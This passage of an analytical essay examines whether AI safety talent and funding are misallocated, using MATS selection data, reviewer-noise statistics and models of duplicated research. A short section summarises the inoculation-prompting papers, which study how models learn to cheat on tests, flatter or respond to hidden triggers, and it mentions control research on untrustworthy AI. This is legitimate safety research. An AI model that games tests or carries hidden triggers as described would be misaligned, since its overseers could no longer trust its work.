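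If employers are right about this, unplaced juniors result from a shortage elsewhere, and hiring them immediately would do little good. Any misallocation would have happened earlier, when funders paid to train more juniors than the field could absorb. Fellowships also draw on the same scarce senior researchers, since MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. Mentoring a fellow takes time that a senior researcher could spend on a new employee, though the fellow may later become that employee.

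The interviews can't establish how large the shortage is. MATS chose the organisations, reported impressions instead of counts, and was asking for donations at the time. Employers also have an incentive to blame a shortage of supervisors rather than their own caution. Some people with 15 years or more in government, law or technology say they can't get hired either, including one who went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. They may lack the research background that employers want, or employers may be mistaking unfamiliar experience for weakness.

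Other findings from the interviews look more like avoidable waste. Some large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits prevented them. Employers also relied heavily on endorsements from people they trusted, which puts graduates with less well-known mentors at a disadvantage. Interviewees suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, and some wanted four-week work trials that would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. If either change led employers to hire people they now reject, and those people did well, it would show that some of the present selectivity was a mistake.

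### Measuring mismatch

Labour economists have a standard measure of how badly vacancies and job seekers fit together. Ayşegül Şahin, Joseph Song and colleagues developed it in *Mismatch Unemployment* (2014) to explain why American unemployment rose so much around the 2008 recession. They divided the labour market into categories and estimated how many more people employers would hire if job seekers were spread across these categories in the best way. Mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise.

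In its simplest form, the index is

M = 1 − Σ (vᵢ/V)^α (uᵢ/U)^(1−α),

where vᵢ and uᵢ are the vacancies and job seekers in category i, and V and U are the totals. The exponent α measures how strongly hiring depends on the number of vacancies, and a common value is a half. The index is 0 when every category has the same number of seekers per vacancy, and it rises towards 1 as the two drift apart.

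Suppose AI safety had 100 vacancies and 400 job seekers, divided into categories as follows, and monthly hires in each category were a tenth of the square root of the product of its vacancies and job seekers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Vacancies | Seekers now | Hires a month now | Seekers at best split | Hires a month at best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior research | 10 | 360 | 6 | 40 | 2 |
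| Senior research and management | 90 | 40 | 6 | 360 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 12 | 400 | 20 |

The index is 1 − (√(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.9 × 0.1)) = 0.4, so the field would be losing 40% of the hires it could make. Recovering them would require turning 320 juniors into senior researchers and managers, which no training programme can do in a month. The index therefore measures distance from an ideal that may not be feasible. Only the part of that distance that better training, recruitment or information could remove counts as misallocation.

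The index also doesn't measure an overall shortage of jobs. It is 0 at the best split, even though there are still four seekers for every vacancy. Its value depends on the categories as well. Merging the two rows would reduce it to 0, while dividing a few dozen vacancies into many small categories would raise it by chance alone.

To calculate it for AI safety, a researcher would need vacancies by type of work, seniority and location on the same dates, including jobs that employers don't advertise. They would also need the number of people looking for each kind of job, counting each person once however many applications they sent, and monthly hires to estimate α. Job boards supply part of the vacancy data. The count of job seekers is missing, but fellowships could produce much of it by combining their applicant lists. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that organisations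 are already preparing a shared database of rejected applicants, but says that data protection law may not allow one.

### Following the people who missed out

The most useful missing study would follow rejected and waitlisted applicants for two years and record what they do. MATS's summer 2026 cohort would be a good first group to study because its records separate the 126 people offered places, the 63 waitlisted, and the 330 who had a work test or interview but were not ranked. Following a random sample of those rejected earlier would show whether the composite score also screened out people who later did well.

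Every six months, researchers would ask everyone about their jobs, grants, degrees, further fellowships and research output, and whether they were still looking for safety work. They should decide in advance what counts as safety work and have someone classify each job without knowing whether its holder had received an offer. They should also distinguish people who left the field because they couldn't find a position from those who left because they preferred something else.

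| What the waitlisted people are doing after two years | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Working in AI safety about as often as those offered places | They found another way in, and the fellowship made little difference to who stayed |
| Often outside the field after failing to find a position | The field lost people whom its own mentors had ranked |
| Often outside the field by choice | Little sign of misallocation |

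Mentors ranked the waitlisted people lower, so part of any difference between the groups would reflect ability rather than the fellowship. Comparing the last people offered places with the first on the waitlist would reduce this problem but leave very few cases. Even with all 126 people offered places and all 63 on the waitlist, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points, such as 80% against 60%. Pooling three cohorts of that size would reduce the detectable gap to about 11 points.

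Fellowships raise money partly on their placement rates, so they have some reason to hesitate over a good comparison group, which might show that they add little. But according to *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, several fellowship leaders have said they very much want to know what difference their programmes make. The main practical difficulty would probably be response rates, since people who have left the field are the least likely to answer. Researchers would need to ask applicants for consent when they apply, pay them to respond, and look up public profiles for those who don't.

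## How much of who gets funded or hired is chance?

A follow-up of rejected applicants would almost certainly find some who turned out better than people who were accepted. Such cases can come from selection noise, since the same panel might have decided differently a week later, though critics tend to read them as bias or as proof that a funder has the wrong priorities.

The remedy depends on why the applicant was rejected. If a second panel with the same instructions would have accepted the applicant, the first panel made an error, and more careful reviewing might prevent some similar errors. If every panel the funder could assemble would have rejected the applicant, the cause is what the funder is looking for, and adding reviewers won't help.

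### How often a noisy score picks the wrong people

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places and a panel takes the 50 with the highest scores. The scores correlate 0.5 with true quality, where 0 means they carry no information and 1 means they match quality perfectly. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, the panel picks only 12 of the true best 50 and rejects the other 38.

The table gives the same calculation for other correlations. Average quality is in standard deviations above the average applicant. The last column assumes a second, equally accurate panel whose errors are unrelated to the first panel's.

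| Correlation of score with quality | Chosen who belong to the true top 5% | Average quality of those chosen | Chosen whom a second panel would also choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 0.6 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.0 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.1 | 100% |

A panel with a correlation of 0.5 still does far better than a lottery, which would pick two or three of the best 50 applicants. About 88% of the people the panel chooses are better than the average applicant, and it gets half the improvement over random selection that a perfect panel would. But it can't reliably find the very best, which is one more reason a single brilliant rejected applicant proves little.

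Two such panels would agree on only 6 of their 50 choices. Real panels probably agree more often, partly because they share biases. If both overrate graduates of famous universities, for example, they will agree more without being more accurate.

### What the MATS records show

The most detailed evidence on selection in AI safety is the May 2026 analysis that supplied the figures for the MATS waitlist. It uses application records and mentors' ratings that presumably came from MATS. The website lists no author, and MATS doesn't appear to have commented on the analysis publicly. The cohort size in the analysis matches the one on MATS's official page for its Summer 2026 programme.

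MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests a lot of noise. It found that the information in people's applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' later ratings of them in three successive cohorts, with samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows.

CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted well who got in. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of only −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between test scores and mentors' ratings.

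MATS used a composite score to shortlist applicants for summer 2026. Language models graded each application, and for empirical research the score gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills. Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran a joint stream, had their own five-hour engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and test scores among 87 people, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26.

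The explained variance is probably too high, because a model with many inputs and few people will fit some of the noise. The models seem to have used about five inputs for the first cohort and nine for the other two. That many random inputs would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance by chance. The usual correction lowers the explained variance to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

It also seems that nobody checked the text closely. The text says that applications explained less than 25% of the variance, but two of its three figures are higher. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives samples of 37 and 58 for the first two cohorts instead of 57 and 67. Another page says that streams ranked 60 to 70% of the top tenth of applicants, which is impossible if they ranked 29% of the top fifth, as its table shows.

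MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application data partly predicted which fellows would publish. When a fellow who later published was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the one who published a higher chance of publishing about three times in four. That figure is optimistic because the model was tested on the same people it was fitted to. Much of the model's predictive power came from past publications.

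### Why a useful score can look useless

All three discouraging findings come from people who had already passed some selection, which causes a problem called range restriction. If a programme admits only people with high scores, its fellows' scores will all be similar, and small differences between them can't explain much of the difference in how they perform. Selecting on the score may have kept out people who would have struggled, but those people's performance is never rated.

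Let r be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and u the spread of scores among those selected divided by the spread among everyone. If selection depends only on the score, the correlation among those selected is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

When a programme takes the top 5% of applicants by score, the standard deviation of scores among those admitted is about 0.37 times that among all applicants. A correlation of 0.5 between score and later performance among all applicants then shrinks to 0.21 among those admitted, and a correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.12. With 60 fellows, the 95% interval extends about 0.25 either side of the estimated correlation, so a study of a single cohort could easily find no clear correlation even if the score predicted performance fairly well among all applicants.

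MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows a drop of this kind. Among all applicants for empirical research, an applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher composite score than an unranked applicant in 82% of pairs. Among those who had passed the shortlist, the figure was 68%. Range restriction does not explain all of that drop, because the 82% was inflated by the fact that streams could hardly rank applicants whom the composite had kept from reaching them.

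The work test result is the weakest of the three. The 87 people had already passed the shortlist and a further cut. If their composite scores varied half as much as those of all applicants, the top of the interval, 0.26, would correspond to about 0.48 in the full pool. The score could therefore be worthless or fairly useful. MATS gives a similar warning.

The coding test needs a different calculation because admission also depended on other things. Suppose MATS admitted one applicant in ten and gave equal weight to the test and to everything else. People who got in with a poor test score must have been unusually strong in other ways, so a test that correlated 0.35 with performance among all applicants would correlate only about 0.09 among fellows. The pooled correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. So the test probably wasn't that useful, although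 it may have been slightly useful. The analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight, but MATS still lists a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, possibly a different one, for its winter 2027 cohort.

Range restriction also changes what the explained variance means. If we assume that predicted performance varied half as much among fellows as among all applicants, the corrected figures of 23% and 12% would correspond to correlations of about 0.74 and 0.59 in the full pool. The first cohort's correlation would still be zero, but the records can't rule out that MATS selects fairly well.

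Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60 to 69% of the variation in ratings on four supposedly separate qualities, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans correlated only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with the mentors' ratings. If half the variation in ratings came from how generous each mentor was, even a perfect application score could explain only the other half.

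MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors as researchers, offer a parallel. In a study that also included only people who had been admitted, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that no applicant metric predicted how students performed, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

A programme can get round range restriction by letting in some people its score would exclude. MATS did this on a small scale. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 118 applicants who missed the normal shortlist but reached mentors on a language model's recommendation, and streams ranked 13 of them (11%). Streams also ranked five of the 14 applicants who advanced because of a high coding score. The composite had therefore excluded some people whom mentors wanted. The analysis compares these groups with 892 other rejected applicants, none of whom a stream ranked, but nearly all of them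 never reached a mentor, so this is little evidence that mentors didn't want them. If mentors would have ranked just 2% of them, MATS missed about 18 people, compared with 147 whom streams did rank for empirical research.

### Two panels, one set of applications

A more direct way to measure noise is to have different people judge the same cases. In an experiment that copied the NIH's review process, 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 grant applications and showed no agreement about the applications' quality, either in scores or in written comments. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were only comparing good applications with each other.

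In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave 166 submitted papers, covering the full range of quality, to two independent committees. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of them. The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%, compared with about 35% if they had chosen at random. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee.

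The 2014 NeurIPS result is about what you would expect if each committee's judgement had a respectable 0.66 correlation with true quality and the two committees' errors were unrelated. If the same committees had accepted only 5% of papers, they would have agreed on only a fifth of their choices. MATS and many funders are that selective, so their decisions would look more arbitrary than NeurIPS's even if their reviewers were equally good.

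Agreement between reviewers varies a lot across other research funders. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of EU research fellowships, even before they met to discuss a proposal. An AI safety funder can't assume that any of these results applies to it.

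Agreement between reviewers also depends on the quality of the application. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the best ones, regardless of the reviewers' expertise. Their scores were closer together for the best applications, but those applications were near the funding line, where a small difference in score changes the decision.

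SFF and Lightcone Commons could produce similar figures with fairly little extra work, because each already has several evaluators assess the same applicants. SFF could publish how much its recommenders' valuations of a typical application differ, without identifying anyone.

### When reviewers ought to disagree

Not all disagreement between reviewers is error. *Factors associated with inter-rater agreement in grant peer review* points out that no reviewer knows a whole field, so people with different expertise will reach different conclusions, and a funder may want them to. If a lawyer finds a fatal flaw in a policy proposal that two engineers admire, the engineers' reviews shouldn't be counted as two independent votes against hers.

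Differences in what mentors look for could explain some of the selection results at MATS. Its analysis suggests that mentors who study the internals of models care more about mathematics, while those working on control, meaning ways to contain untrustworthy AI systems, care more about software engineering and soft skills. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got in after rejections from eight of nine streams and two other fellowships, and advises others to accept that luck plays a part. But the stream that accepted this applicant may have been looking for something different from the other eight.

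The evidence that streams differ in how closely they agree with the central composite is weaker than it looks. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports correlations between 25 streams' rankings and the composite that run from −0.60 to 0.88. Most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer, and a stream that ranks only five people will often have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. The spread across all 25 is almost exactly what chance would produce if every stream had the same weak underlying correlation with the composite.

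If disagreement mostly came from useful differences between reviewers, those differences should help to predict it. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, using reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other, among other factors. Most of the effects were small. This is some evidence against the view that disagreement is mainly a sign of complementary expertise, though reviewers may differ in ways that aren't recorded in any database.

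*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no link between reviewers' disagreement and later citations among 227 applications that had won funding through the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Applications with better average scores were cited more. Disagreement might still be a sign of bold projects that would be rejected on their average scores. The data don't include disputed applications that weren't funded, and those might have been the boldest.

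In AI safety, the objection has more force, because reviewers often disagree about which work helps at all. A reviewer who thinks public advocacy is harmful will reject an advocacy group every time. A funder can separate this from noise by having the same reviewers rescore some applications months later, when they have forgotten their first scores. Any change in a reviewer's score without new information is noise. A difference between two reviewers that persists is a disagreement about the work, and averaging their scores won't settle who is right.

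### Second reviews, shared lists and lotteries

A funder could first measure how noisy its decisions are. It could send a random tenth of its applications, plus extra applications near the cutoff, to a second panel that can't see the first panel's scores. With 100 applications reviewed twice, it would know the rate of disagreement to within about 9 percentage points. The second panel needs different people. If a language model does the scoring, running the same model again would mostly repeat its errors.

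More reviewers would also improve the decisions. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, one reviewer's score correlates about 0.55 with the verdict of a very large panel, and the average of three reviewers' scores correlates 0.75. For a programme taking the top 5%, using three reviewers instead of one raises the share of selected applicants whom the large panel would also have selected from 28% to 44%. It also triples the reviewing time, so it makes most sense for applications near the cutoff. Noise counts as misallocation only where reducing it is worth the extra time, and because grantmakers and mentors are so scarce, it sometimes won't be.

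Noise strengthens the case for passing near misses on to other programmes. In the example of 1,000 applicants and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 people chosen include 12 of the true best 50, the next 50 include about 7, and the other 900 include 31. Someone on the near-miss list is therefore about four times as likely to be among the true best 50 as someone further down. But most of the best 50 whom the panel rejected are further down, and another programme could find them only by assessing everybody again.

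Applicants can get a second judgement by reapplying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people, about a quarter of the summer 2026 pool, who had applied before. MATS encourages reapplying and says it routinely accepts people after many attempts. A later acceptance doesn't prove that the earlier rejection was a mistake, since the applicant may have improved or faced weaker competition. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* shows, with data from New York City's high schools, that one new applicant can change the result for others when places are limited.

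Some funders draw lots between applicants whom reviewers can't separate. Suppose two applicants' scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The applicant with the higher score is better only 53% of the time, so an hour spent arguing over which to choose is mostly wasted.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal qualifies, and the winners are drawn at random from those that do. In a survey of applicants, 63% accepted this method for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% wanted it for other kinds of grant. The Swiss National Science Foundation restricts its lottery to applications near the funding line that its panels rate as equal. These examples show that a lottery is workable and that many applicants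 will tolerate it, but they don't show whether the projects turn out as well as those a panel would have picked.

AI safety funders have a particular reason to be cautious about lotteries, because some projects could do harm, but they could let any reviewer remove a proposal from the draw. A lottery would give them the fair comparison between funded and rejected projects that the field lacks. If the organisers of the grantmaking.ai round had funded the clear favourites and drawn lots among the other endorsed projects, the winners and losers of the draw would have differed only by luck, and comparing them over several such rounds could have shown how much difference a grant makes.

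## When is duplicated work a waste?

A funder may pay a second panel to review an application because a second opinion exposes mistakes. Repeating research can be useful for the same reason. Anyone who complains that several AI safety teams are doing the same thing therefore needs to say what they mean, since people use "duplication" for at least four things.

- Replication: a team deliberately repeats another team's work to check the result.
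- Parallel attempts: several teams knowingly tackle the same unsolved problem.
- Unknowing repetition: a team does work that another team has done or is already doing, without being aware of it.
- Overlapping services: several organisations offer much the same thing to the same people.

Replication is easiest to defend when somebody is about to act on a result. Suppose a safety technique has a 50% chance of working, and each experiment gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. One positive result raises the chance to 90%. If a second, independent experiment agrees, the chance rises to 98.8%. There is an 18% chance that it will disagree, which would bring the estimate back to 50%. *Simultaneous Redundant Research*, a short forum post, proposes that some teams copy another team's plan and carry it out at the same time instead of waiting for the first result. Teams would find errors sooner, and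 a delay at one team wouldn't hold up the answer. The proposal is meant for a field that has little time and more teams than separate problems, and AI safety may not have the spare teams.

Overlapping services need a different calculation because their output adds up. Two fellowships that train 40 people each give the field 80 trained people, whereas two solutions to one problem are worth little more than one. The possible waste is in overhead. If the two fellowships together spend $2m a year on administration that a merged programme could do for $1.2m (both figures are invented), staying separate costs $800,000 a year, enough for about 30 stipends and compute budgets at MATS's rates. In return, applicants get a second chance to be assessed, and the field has a fallback if one organisation closes, as the LTFF did.

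Unknowing repetition is the most likely of the four to be wasteful, because nobody decided that the second team was worth its cost. The second team may still have produced a useful replication.

### Most of the money on one topic

Concentration is a separate matter. A funder can spend most of its money on one topic without paying for the same project twice.

In late 2024, a forum user spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants by topic. Of the $28m granted that year, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Funding for all other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for benchmarks, but the projects could all have been different, since one benchmark might test hacking and another scientific research.

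The figures are also rough. The user classified most grants by name alone and expected some errors. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that two months of the year remained and that the website didn't yet show every approved grant, so the total was too low to compare with earlier years. If another $12m had gone to other topics, the share for evaluations would have dropped from 68% to 48%.

The user's real complaint was that evaluations can show when dangerous AI arrives but can't prevent it. The staff member thought that alarming results could persuade people to adopt safeguards. Counting grants can't settle this disagreement. Under the equal-margins rule, a large share of funding for one topic is a problem only if the last dollar spent there does less good than it would elsewhere.

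Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for 2025 or 2026. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant lists are much longer, but they cover far more than technical research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists that year's papers by research agenda. It could show which topics are crowded, but it covers papers rather than funding, and mostly includes work that is ready to be written up. The 68% describes about ten months of 2024, and it is unknown whether the concentration lasted.

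### How many teams should try?

Suppose solving a problem is worth 1 unit of good, and each team has an independent 0.3 chance of solving it. An extra team adds value only if all the others fail. The first team therefore adds 0.30, the second 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the third 0.147 and the fourth 0.103. In general, the nth team adds 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹.

Whether a team is redundant depends on what else it could do. A funder who values a team's best alternative at 0.20 should support two teams. A funder who values it at 0.10 should support four, because a fifth would add just 0.072. These two funders could agree on everything about the problem and still disagree about whether the third and fourth teams are a waste.

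Teams that use similar methods tend to fail together, which makes each extra team less valuable. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model this for two teams in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. If the teams' successes have a correlation of r, it is as if they share one outcome with probability r and are otherwise independent. The second team then adds 0.21 × (1 − r). The table extends the model to four teams by assuming that either all share one outcome or all are independent.

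| | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team adds | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Second team adds | 0.210 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Third team adds | 0.147 | 0.110 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Fourth team adds | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Best number if the alternative is worth 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best number if the alternative is worth 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the alternative is worth 0.20, a correlation of 0.05 is enough to make the second team a mistake. But correlation can be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that in basic research there is sometimes only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If three approaches each have a 0.3 chance of being the right one, and three teams each try a different one, each team adds the full 0.3.

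Teams may also resemble each other more if they rely on the same AI models. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes two teams that used the same model to solve the same problem in July 2026. Neither knew of the other, although both had heard about the problem at a talk earlier that month. This is only one case, so we can't tell from it how common such duplication is.

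*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts falls as the cost of each one rises. So a funder can more easily justify ten $3,000 pilots on one problem than ten $3m projects.

### Why researchers might crowd together

Researchers choose most projects themselves, and they may not spread out across approaches as a funder would like. Dasgupta and Maskin compared the projects two rival teams would choose with those best for society. In their main model, the winner receives the full value of the discovery, even if the runner-up would have produced something nearly as good. A team that moves to a more unusual approach makes it more likely that one team succeeds when the other fails. Part of the benefit to society comes through the rival's success, so the team doesn't take it into account. Dasgupta and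 Maskin tentatively conclude that academics work on projects that are "far too similar".

They also considered projects that either succeed or fail. When both teams succeed, society gains nothing from the second success, so a team that earned credit only for succeeding alone would choose the project that was best for society. The more credit a team gets for a shared success, the less reason it has to look for a different approach.

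In practice, the loser of a scientific race gets quite a lot of credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that structural biologists whose rivals published first were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own work. One person hiring AI governance researchers has said that it wouldn't count much against an applicant if someone else released similar work at the same time. That is fair to the applicant, but in this model it also encourages people to work on the same things.

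Competition can also help. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding a molecule's structure. In one version, a method that n people use succeeds with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is its highest possible chance of success and k sets how quickly adding people raises the chance toward p. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, p is 50% for one method and 30% for the other, and the two can't both succeed.

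If all 20 chemists sensibly pick the better method, the chance of success is 49%. The best split is 11 and 9, which raises the chance to almost 70%. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some will move to the less crowded method. They will settle at 14 and 6, so even selfish chemists have a 68% chance of success, close to that of the best split.

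This works only if one person can make progress alone. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until many people use them. Suppose 100 chemists all use the better method, and each method needs 40 people to reach its full potential. Under his formula, a chemist who switched alone would cut their chance of the prize from 0.5% to about 0.06%, so nobody switches, though a group of eleven would gain by switching together. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this by moving their whole group. A philanthropic funder could also solve it by paying for a new team to work on a neglected approach.

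But a funder shouldn't reward novelty for its own sake. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that deliberately seeking new approaches isn't always the best strategy, and that an influential argument for dividing research labour contains errors.

### What races do to quality

Teams competing to publish first may also do worse work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this with the Protein Data Bank, an archive that records when scientists worked on each protein structure and how well their models fit the experimental data. They predicted each structure's importance from what scientists knew beforehand, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

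The more important structures were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that had less reason to publish first, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the decline. Important structures may also be harder to solve, which could explain some of it.

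Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $1.5bn and $8.8bn since 1971. The estimate covers only the cost of improving rushed work, not the cost of every project that two teams both pursued.

AI safety researchers can probably repeat many experiments more cheaply than biologists can, and an early result matters more to people who expect transformative AI soon. So the size of the effect may be quite different in AI safety. But a rushed safety test could mislead a company about whether its model is safe, and the field has no objective quality score that would reveal the problem.

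Competition can also lead people to hide failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models firms that keep quiet about dead ends because they benefit when competitors waste time on them. AI companies' safety teams could have a similar incentive, although many of their researchers presumably want others to succeed.

### Parallel discoveries in AI safety

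In a well-known case from autumn 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published a paper on sparse autoencoders within weeks of one by a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into separate concepts. The two teams studied different language models, so each paper gave some evidence that the other's result was not a quirk of one model.

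It happened again in December 2024 with an improvement to the same tool. Ordinary sparse autoencoders sometimes lose general concepts. For example, a unit that detects words beginning with E may stop responding to "elephant" because another unit already covers that word. The improved version trains several autoencoders of increasing size, each contained in the next, so that the smallest has to learn the general concepts.

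Noa Nabeshima published *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* a week before Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) independently published the same idea under the same name in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. They called this a natural replication. Their post also compared Matryoshka autoencoders with ordinary ones on a standard set of tests. General concepts disappeared into specific ones at a rate of about 0.03 in the Matryoshka versions, compared with 0.29 in the largest ordinary versions.

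The two groups then published a single conference paper together, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). Some of their original work probably overlapped, but the second team's tests were useful and the groups stopped competing.

The clearest recent case of researchers unknowingly repeating each other's work is inoculation prompting, a way to stop a model from learning bad behaviour in its training data. If the data include programs that cheat on tests, for example, researchers give each training example an instruction to cheat, and the model then cheats less when the instruction is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published separate papers on the method in October, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

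According to *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, the teams found out about each other too late for merging to make sense. They agreed on a name and a release date instead, which removed any reason to race at the end. The Wichers paper's team included people from Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS, among others, so good connections weren't enough to prevent the overlap.

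The two teams ran mostly different experiments. Tan and colleagues tested the method on hidden triggers and on traits that spread unexpectedly from narrow training, while Wichers and colleagues tested it on cheating, flattery and toxic language. Their results also conflicted. In one of the Tan team's experiments, an instruction that fitted only half the training data worked much less well. The Wichers team found that a similar mismatch did little harm when half the programs cheated, and suggested further experiments to find out why.

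*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* later repeated and extended seven of the two papers' experiments to test whether adding any distinctive prompt during training causes part of the effect. This replication was deliberate, and the earlier disagreement gave people a reason to want it.

The teams might still have done better if they had met sooner and divided up the experiments or freed some people for other work. The announcement doesn't include each team's start date or the hours they spent on the same steps, so nobody can calculate the loss. These cases are also unrepresentative, because both teams succeeded and published. Dasgupta and Maskin note that counting such coincidences understates duplicated effort, since historians rarely record the teams that tried and failed.

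### Measuring overlap

A researcher could look for overlap by using software to turn each paper's abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and then pick out the closest pairs. A good starting point would be the information that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has assembled on AI safety papers from 35 labs and various other authors.

The main problem is that papers can use similar words for different work. The inoculation papers have the same main title partly because their teams coordinated, and they mostly describe different experiments. Similar work can also appear under different names. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explores the same Russian-doll idea, but its title doesn't mention it.

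The software would also produce many false matches. A set of 1,000 abstracts contains 499,500 pairs. If 20 pairs are real duplicates and the software finds them all but wrongly flags one in every thousand other pairs, it will produce about 520 matches, of which only 4% are real.

Published papers also leave out abandoned projects and work that nobody wrote up. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many AI safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend the time it takes to write a paper. Grant proposals would reveal overlap earlier, but most are private, and quite different projects may look alike because applicants describe them in terms they think a funder likes.

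Coding grant databases by hand avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on the categories. A category as broad as "evaluations" would make dozens of different tests look like duplicates, while very narrow categories would hide real overlap. Coders could record each project's question, method and intended output separately, and count two projects as duplicates only if all three match. Two people should code every project independently, preferably from the full proposal, since it is often hard to tell from a grant's title what the work involves.

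Only interviews can show whether teams knew about each other. A researcher could ask when each team started, when it learned of the other and what it would have done if it had known earlier. But memories are unreliable, and people may shade their answers. A team that published second may want to stress that its work was independent, and a funder may prefer to say it planned the overlap. Teams that gave up are also hard to find.

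Hill and Stein had an easier task because the Protein Data Bank groups identical structures and records dates. A study of AI safety would probably have to combine methods. It could use software to find similar proposals submitted to several funders, ask two experts to read the closest pairs, and then interview the teams. An overlap would count as misallocation only if a team could have done something more useful and could have learned of the other project with reasonable effort.

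A public register of planned projects would make such overlaps easier to avoid, but it could also start races. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first, which discourages people from sharing their plans. It would be safer for funders who already see many confidential applications to ask two applicants with similar plans whether they would like to meet.

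## Can anyone show misallocation without agreeing on the best allocation?

Two teams that repeat each other's work waste money only if one of them could have done something more valuable, and judging that requires a standard of value. Every indicator of misallocation has this problem, because it compares what funders did with what they would have done if they had allocated well by some standard. If the two differ, either the funders allocated badly or the standard is wrong.

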